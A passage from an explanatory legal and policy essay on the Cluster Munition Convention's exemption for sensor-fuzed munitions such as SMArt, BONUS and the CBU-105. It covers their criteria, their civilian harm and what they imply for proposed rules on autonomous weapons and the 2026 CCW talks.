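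Suppose a battery fires a BONUS shell at a tank that an observer has reported on a road. By the time the submunitions begin to search, the tank has driven under a bridge and a lorry has pulled up nearby. If the lorry's size and heat fall within the stored limits, a submunition fires at it, and the weapon still meets the third criterion.

The risk is greater when gunners know only roughly where the target is. General Dynamics OTS (2017) advertises SMArt as very effective against targets with "large target location errors". This is a military advantage, but the gunners then have to know about civilian traffic over a larger area. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to engine heat, whose user needs to know that civilian vehicles also match its target profile. Jenzen-Jones reports that the latest Russian submunitions can work with a system that identifies friendly forces. This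 protects Russian tanks but not civilian lorries, which would have no reason to carry the equipment.

The general law on attacks applies to exempt weapons too, and is supposed to cover what the criteria leave out. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. Before the Convention, the legal case against cluster munitions rested mainly on this rule, according to a note published by the United Nations. Attackers must also take precautions, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A shell with a coarse target profile may be acceptable against a tank column in an empty desert but unlawful to fire on a busy road, even though it meets all five criteria.

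What people do before they fire therefore matters a great deal. The Ukrainians who hit the T-90M had first found it with a reconnaissance drone, so they knew a tank was there. In Yemen, Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the places where it documented CBU-105 attacks. One attack, on the port town of Hodaida in December 2015, injured a woman and two children in their homes. The skeet reached people's houses even though it meets the criterion on targets and Textron's spokesman said it was made for use against armoured vehicles.

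### The American objection

American critics thought the criteria exempted the wrong weapons. Groves and Bromund objected that the Convention exempted European shells that had never been used but banned the CBU-105, which had similar sensors and fail-safe devices and had already worked in combat. The CBU-105 also has a guidance kit, which the exempt shells lack. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, calculated in a 2008 brief that one CBU-105 could replace 16 older bombs carrying 3,200 submunitions in total. Groves, Bromund and the institute all blamed European states for protecting their own weapons.

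The charge of self-interest is largely fair as an account of the bargaining, since the owners of SMArt and BONUS did keep them, but it doesn't show that the treaty draws the line in the wrong place. Groves and Bromund also reverse the weight criterion, writing that exempt submunitions may weigh no more than four kilograms when the treaty requires them to weigh more than four. The CBU-105's 3.4-kilogram skeet would pass their version, which makes the ban on that weapon look odder than it is.

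Guidance does not resolve the concern about area effects either, because it brings the bomb close to the intended point, but 40 skeets then search the ground around it. In April 2003 an American air controller, John Knight, called for 16 of the bombs against vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge near Kirkuk. He said afterwards that they had taken over more enemy "real estate" than 16 ordinary bombs could have. He was praising the bombs for the area they covered. Together they carried 640 skeets, and a limit on the number of submunitions per bomb makes an attack of this kind harder.

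The critics have a better case on accuracy. If an unguided shell opens over the wrong place, its submunitions search the wrong area, and none of the five criteria addresses this. Negotiators in Dublin dropped the phrase "within a pre-defined area", which might have given states a basis for asking how accurately a shell delivers its submunitions.

Groves and Bromund based their argument from combat on an attack near Al Hillah in April 2003, in which two CBU-105s destroyed about two dozen Iraqi vehicles and left no reported duds. Later failures in Yemen weakened that argument. The Pentagon's 2017 policy requires new cluster munitions to meet at least one of three standards, one of which is that the Convention did not prohibit the munition when the policy was issued. The United States thus treats the exemption as sufficient grounds for buying BONUS, but does not accept that weapons outside it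 are unfit to use.

### Are the five criteria enough?

A hypothetical shell meets all five criteria on paper but leaves a fifth of its submunitions unexploded in war. If meeting the criteria is sufficient, the shell remains lawful. If the exemption's opening words are a continuing test of effects, the shell becomes a cluster munition once there is evidence of the failures, and a State Party that owns it must stop using it and destroy its stock.

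International law requires states to interpret treaties in light of their object and purpose, which supports a continuing test of weapons' effects because the exemption itself states the treaty's purpose. The criteria concern design, and Lebanon and Yemen both showed that a design feature can be present and still fail. The limits on number and weight also reflect what weapon-makers could build in 2008. A test of effects would let states respond to a new weapon that met those limits but caused the same harms. It would also be consistent with the treaty's negotiation, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted an exclusion. Human Rights Watch argued in Wellington that governments should have to prove that sensor-fuzed weapons do not cause unacceptable harm. Combat use produces evidence for judging whether they do.

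The grammar supports the opposite reading, that a munition need only have the five characteristics. The exemption covers a munition that "in order to avoid" the two harms "has all of the following characteristics", so the harms explain the requirement rather than add to it. The Convention does not define "indiscriminate area effects" or state how much risk from unexploded submunitions is too much. If avoiding the harms were a separate condition, a strict reading of "avoid", which replaced MacKay's "minimise", would disqualify almost every munition, because every type of explosive munition sometimes fails. A looser reading would need a threshold, and the states in Dublin had rejected failure rates as a test. Each owner would also be judging whether its own weapon met the condition.

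The second reading is more natural, but field evidence still matters under it. If a device regularly fails in war to "secure the destruction" of its munition, as the Convention's definition requires, there is a good argument that it is not a self-destruction mechanism in the treaty's sense, and that the weapon fails the fourth criterion as written. The opening words would then help states decide how much failure is too much. This argument works only for unexploded submunitions. The criterion on targets concerns only design, so a shell that repeatedly hit buses would stay exempt, and only the general law on attacks would restrict its use.

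## What has been drawn from these weapons for rules on autonomy?

Richard Moyes, a former co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, attended the Dublin negotiations where the exemption took shape. He is now a director of Article 36, and until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. He has twice cited sensor-fuzed weapons in writing about autonomy, and his view of what they imply changed in between.

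Moyes spoke at a Norwegian Red Cross side event during the third meeting of the Convention's parties, in Oslo in September 2012. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, an expanded version of his notes, presents sensor-fuzed weapons as a warning. Moyes expected armies to argue that a simple machine can operate lawfully inside a small area for a short time because a commander has assessed what is there. He called such a bounded space a "partition". Sensor-fuzed weapons already work this way, since the commander positions the search area and the sensors and software select the target. The argument from partitions worried Moyes more than any claim that a machine could judge for itself who is a civilian.

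Moyes gave the example of a building in which everyone is known to be an enemy combatant. An army sends in a machine that attacks any human shape, stays inside the walls and soon switches off. It is hard to say which existing rule this breaks, but once states accept it for a building, he saw no clear ground for refusing it for a street or a district. Requiring that no civilian be at any risk would be stricter than the law of war, which tolerates some civilian harm, and Moyes knew of no state that had ruled out sensor-fuzed weapons wherever a civilian object might trigger them. Without such a requirement, commanders would assert case by case that they had weighed the risks, as users of cluster munitions had done for years. He concluded that states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons.

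The exemption partly supports him. It caps the number of submunitions in each munition, and that cap cannot rise without an amendment, but it does not limit the area the submunitions search or the time they take.

### Sensor, analysis, force

By 2019 Moyes wanted to regulate most of these weapons and ban only some. His paper on target profiles for Article 36 sorts weapons by what the commander specifies. With an ordinary artillery shell, it is a place and a time. With a landmine, an anti-missile gun or a sensor-fuzed submunition, it is a kind of thing: a sensor collects data, a machine compares the data with the target profile, and force follows if they match. Moyes calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process". (He puts missiles that home on a signal chosen by a human operator in a separate category, because a person has picked out the particular object.)

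This classification does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. It covers a mine that reacts to any weight above ten kilograms, and it would also cover a drone with the latest image recognition. In both cases the commander does not know exactly where and when force will occur, or what will trigger it. Moyes's proposed rules are meant to keep that uncertainty small enough for a person to make a real legal judgement.

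He would prohibit systems that target people, systems whose target profiles can change during use, and systems whose target profiles the user cannot effectively understand. Users of all other systems would have to know what besides the intended target matches the profile, limit the area and duration of the search, and make their legal judgement close enough to the strike that it is still relevant. They would also have to control how many times the system can apply force and understand how much force each strike involves. They could not rely on the system to detect civilians and avoid striking them.

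In this paper, Moyes uses sensor-fuzed submunitions as evidence that such rules are possible. He lists them with landmines and naval mines as systems that the law already constrains, citing the Convention on Cluster Munitions for its limits on the submunitions' number and active life. But he does not adopt the Convention's method. He writes that limits on the number and scale of strikes need metrics that are "perhaps inevitably arbitrary", and he thinks general principles may be better for now, given the range of technologies involved. The core rules that Article 36 (2024) proposed to the UN Secretary-General require users to limit duration and area, but no longer include a limit on the number of strikes.

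The change has a drawback that Moyes himself identified in 2012. If the duty is to limit the search "such that" a commander can fulfil the law, the commander decides how large is too large, and outsiders can check that decision far less easily than they can count submunitions. A ban on targeting people would stop the machine in the building. But for weapons aimed at vehicles, Moyes's rules now require the partition he had called a slippery slope, with no fixed upper limit.

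### The precedent argument

Moyes uses the exemption to show that states can regulate weapons of this kind. A supporter of autonomous weapons could try to get more out of it:

1. SMArt and BONUS select and strike targets without further human intervention.
2. States knew this in 2008 and left the weapons lawful.
3. They did so because of features that limit the weapons' autonomy.
4. Autonomy limited in this way is therefore acceptable.

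Article 36 and the ICRC both hold the view stated in the first step of the argument, and the Dublin records support the claim about what states knew. The claim about the states' reasons and the conclusion are a reconstruction, which neither organisation endorses.

#### Whether the weapons select their targets

Sensor-fuzed munitions count as autonomous weapon systems under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025. The definition covers any weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets in response to sensor readings and a generalised target profile, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. The ICRC names sensor-fuzed munitions among the examples already in use.

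Some governments define the subject more narrowly. France and Germany declared jointly in 2018 that the talks concerned only fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". Germany added in 2019 that an autonomous system must assess a changing situation without pre-defined goals and reason about how to proceed. A BONUS submunition applies stored limits and would not meet that definition. Switzerland, by contrast, said in 2018 that a weapon could be simple and "unintelligent" in design but highly autonomous in its critical functions. Article 36, which collects these statements, suspects that certain states fear a wide definition would cover weapons they own. That may be true of France, which has BONUS, and of Germany, which makes SMArt, but it does not explain the position of Switzerland, which also has SMArt.

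In the United States, by contrast, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A crew that fires BONUS at three tanks an observer can see has arguably selected the group, leaving the submunitions only to divide the tanks between them, but a crew that fires the same shell at a wood where tanks might be hiding has not selected a specific group. This distinction fits Article 36's later view that autonomy depends on how people use a system and is not a fixed property of an object.

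A state that says its sensor-fuzed shells, such as SMArt, are not autonomous weapons cannot consistently cite their exemption from the Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent for rules on autonomous weapons.

#### What states knew in 2008

The delegates in Dublin knew how the weapons worked, but there is no record of any of them asking whether a machine should choose what to strike. English courts give little weight to an earlier decision on a point that nobody argued, and it makes sense to be equally cautious about treating the exemption as a precedent on autonomy.

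The precedent also comes from a limited group of states. The United States and Russia, which have the most influence over whether the CCW adopts rules on autonomy, never joined the Convention.

#### Why they exempted the weapons

The argument is weakest in claiming that states exempted these weapons because their autonomy was limited. The exemption's opening words name two harms, and neither concerns who or what picks the target.

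One way to test the claim is to ask whether the criteria would still make sense without autonomy. Suppose a rocket released twenty submunitions, each steered by a soldier watching a camera feed. No machine would select targets, but twenty would still be too many and the ones that failed to explode would still need to be disabled, so the criteria on number, self-destruction and self-deactivation would serve the same purposes as before.

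The criterion on targets is an even worse fit. A submunition steered by a soldier might well fail it, because the soldier detects the target. An explosive submunition that would otherwise be banned must therefore be able to find a target itself to be lawful.

A more careful version of the argument, without the claim about motives, is that the criteria limit autonomy in practice. This is partly true. A BONUS shell can strike at most twice, and its submunitions search for less than four seconds, but these limits come mostly from the size of the shell and from gravity. The treaty would allow nine submunitions and sets no limit on search time.

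#### Whether exclusion amounts to approval

An exempt weapon falls outside one treaty, and every other rule still applies to it.

The law on mines shows that excluding a weapon from a treaty can leave open whether its use is acceptable. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers only mines designed to be set off by a person, so anti-vehicle mines are outside it. States did not treat this as approval and kept arguing about anti-vehicle mines in the CCW, and 25 of them issued a declaration in November 2006 on restricting the use of these mines. States can also soon withdraw express permission. A 1996 CCW protocol allowed anti-personnel mines under conditions such as fencing and monitoring, but a year later a large majority of states decided that this was not enough and banned them.

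States argued over the exemption for months and could have deleted it, so its inclusion is good evidence that they were prepared to tolerate these shells. It is much weaker evidence that they approved of a principle behind it, since many accepted it only as part of a larger bargain.

### The criteria beside proposed limits on autonomy

The criteria may be useful as models even if states adopted them for other reasons. The ICRC and Article 36 both want limits on autonomous weapons, and some of these resemble the exemption:

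| Criterion in the exemption | Nearest proposed limit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Number of strikes | The treaty counts per munition, and a battery may fire many |
| More than four kilograms each | None | Article 36 is concerned about too much force per strike, and a minimum weight does nothing to reduce it |
| Single target object | Type of target | The ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks |
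| Electronic self-destruction | Duration | The treaty does not say how soon it must happen |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Duration, as a backup | It mainly protects people who come across duds later |

The lack of a limit on duration is a larger gap than it looks. Suppose a rocket releases nine five-kilogram drones that circle for ten hours over a hundred square kilometres, each designed to find and hit one vehicle. If each drone has the two required electronic devices, the rocket meets all five criteria as written. Nobody in Dublin was thinking of such a weapon, and a state could object that it defeats the purpose stated in the exemption's opening words. But that objection would be difficult to make, because the drones would spread no more explosive force than nine SMArt submunitions do.

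The ICRC seems to have based its proposal for self-destruction on a different treaty. It wants autonomous weapons that a user cannot supervise to have "an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism" and a backup self-deactivation feature, so that they stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. The CCW's 1996 protocol uses almost the same words for what it requires, where feasible, of anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance. That wording at least ties the end of the weapon's active life to its military purpose, which the exemption does not.

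The exemption lacks several of the limits that matter most for autonomy. It does not restrict the area a submunition may search or set any condition about civilians in that area. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It also considers activating one against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

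The exemption also requires nothing of the person who fires the weapon. Both organisations want users to understand what will trigger it, and the ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. A submunition that used machine learning to recognise tanks could qualify for the exemption as easily as one with a simple heat threshold, even if its users could not explain how it recognised them.

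The treaty comes closest to the proposed rules on autonomy in limiting the targeting of people, though it does so only by implication. The ICRC points to the phrase "target object" and quotes the chapter by Bonnie Docherty and colleagues in the Oxford commentary, who take the phrase to mean that the weapons are for use against vehicles or equipment. This is a sensible reading, because the law of war generally distinguishes between persons and objects. Article 36 and the ICRC want an express ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They argue that people should not be killed because they match a pattern of sensor data, and that a sensor cannot reliably tell when a soldier is surrendering or wounded.

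### Who cites the exemption itself

Of the organisations that want new rules, the ICRC makes the most direct use of the exemption. Its 2025 paper quotes Article 2(2)(c) alongside rules on sea mines, landmines, booby traps and incendiary weapons, and concludes that these can provide "indicative baselines" for limits on autonomous weapons. The paper leaves out the weight criterion, the only criterion with no obvious equivalent for autonomous weapons.

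The paper also wrongly presents the criteria as requirements that a cluster munition must meet and as limits on the scope of an attack. Under the treaty, a munition that meets the criteria is not a cluster munition, as a later passage in the paper correctly states. The criteria apply to each munition, however many an army fires, so they do not limit the scope of an attack. The error matters because a limit on each attack would be a much better model for controlling autonomy than the existing criteria.

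The ICRC also states that a sensor-based fuze or a self-deactivation mechanism, both among the exemption's criteria, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If another available weapon would let a person call off the strike and so reduce harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use that one.

Other references are looser. Moyes's 2012 notes discuss sensor-fuzed weapons but not the treaty's criteria, and his 2019 paper paraphrases two of those criteria in one sentence. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) lists cluster munitions among the weapons that treaties have successfully banned or restricted, but does not mention that some weapons were left out. *An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, examines the Oslo Process, which produced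 the Convention, as a model for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The usefulness of that model does not depend on one's view of the exemption in Article 2(2)(c).

States that want existing weapons left out of new rules have mostly had missile defence in mind. Article 36 replied to them in 2024 that systems such as Iron Dome should fall within a treaty but would not be at risk of prohibition, because operators understand them, can control where and for how long they run, and do not use them to target people. SMArt and BONUS would probably pass the same test when gunners know the area they are firing into. Unlike Iron Dome, however, their submunitions cannot be switched off once they have begun to search, which counts against them. Article 36's *Sensor-based targeting systems*, by Anna Turek, would widen the rules further, to cover targeting software even when it only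 makes suggestions to a human operator.

### The CCW talks

Since 2023 a group of government experts has been mandated by the CCW's parties to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In June 2026 the ICRC described the draft's approach as "two-tier": it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale.

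The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

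The parties did not agree on a mandate to negotiate an instrument. In the early hours of 21 November, a compromise text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue their work until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must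 now pursue them outside the CCW, as they did with cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree in November 2006.

Whether SMArt and BONUS would be covered depends on a definition that states have yet to agree. The rolling text of May 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system, in substance, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. Both shells fit that description once fired. If covered, they would fall into the restricted tier, because they are built to attack vehicles and their users can learn what sets them off. A state could still argue that the gunner had already selected the target by firing at a known group of tanks, or that "lethal" excludes a weapon aimed at equipment. The second argument is weak, because the weapon fires a slug through the roof of a crewed vehicle. Løvold called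 the experts' report of September 2026 "heavily watered-down", and the new mandate does not commit states to either tier.
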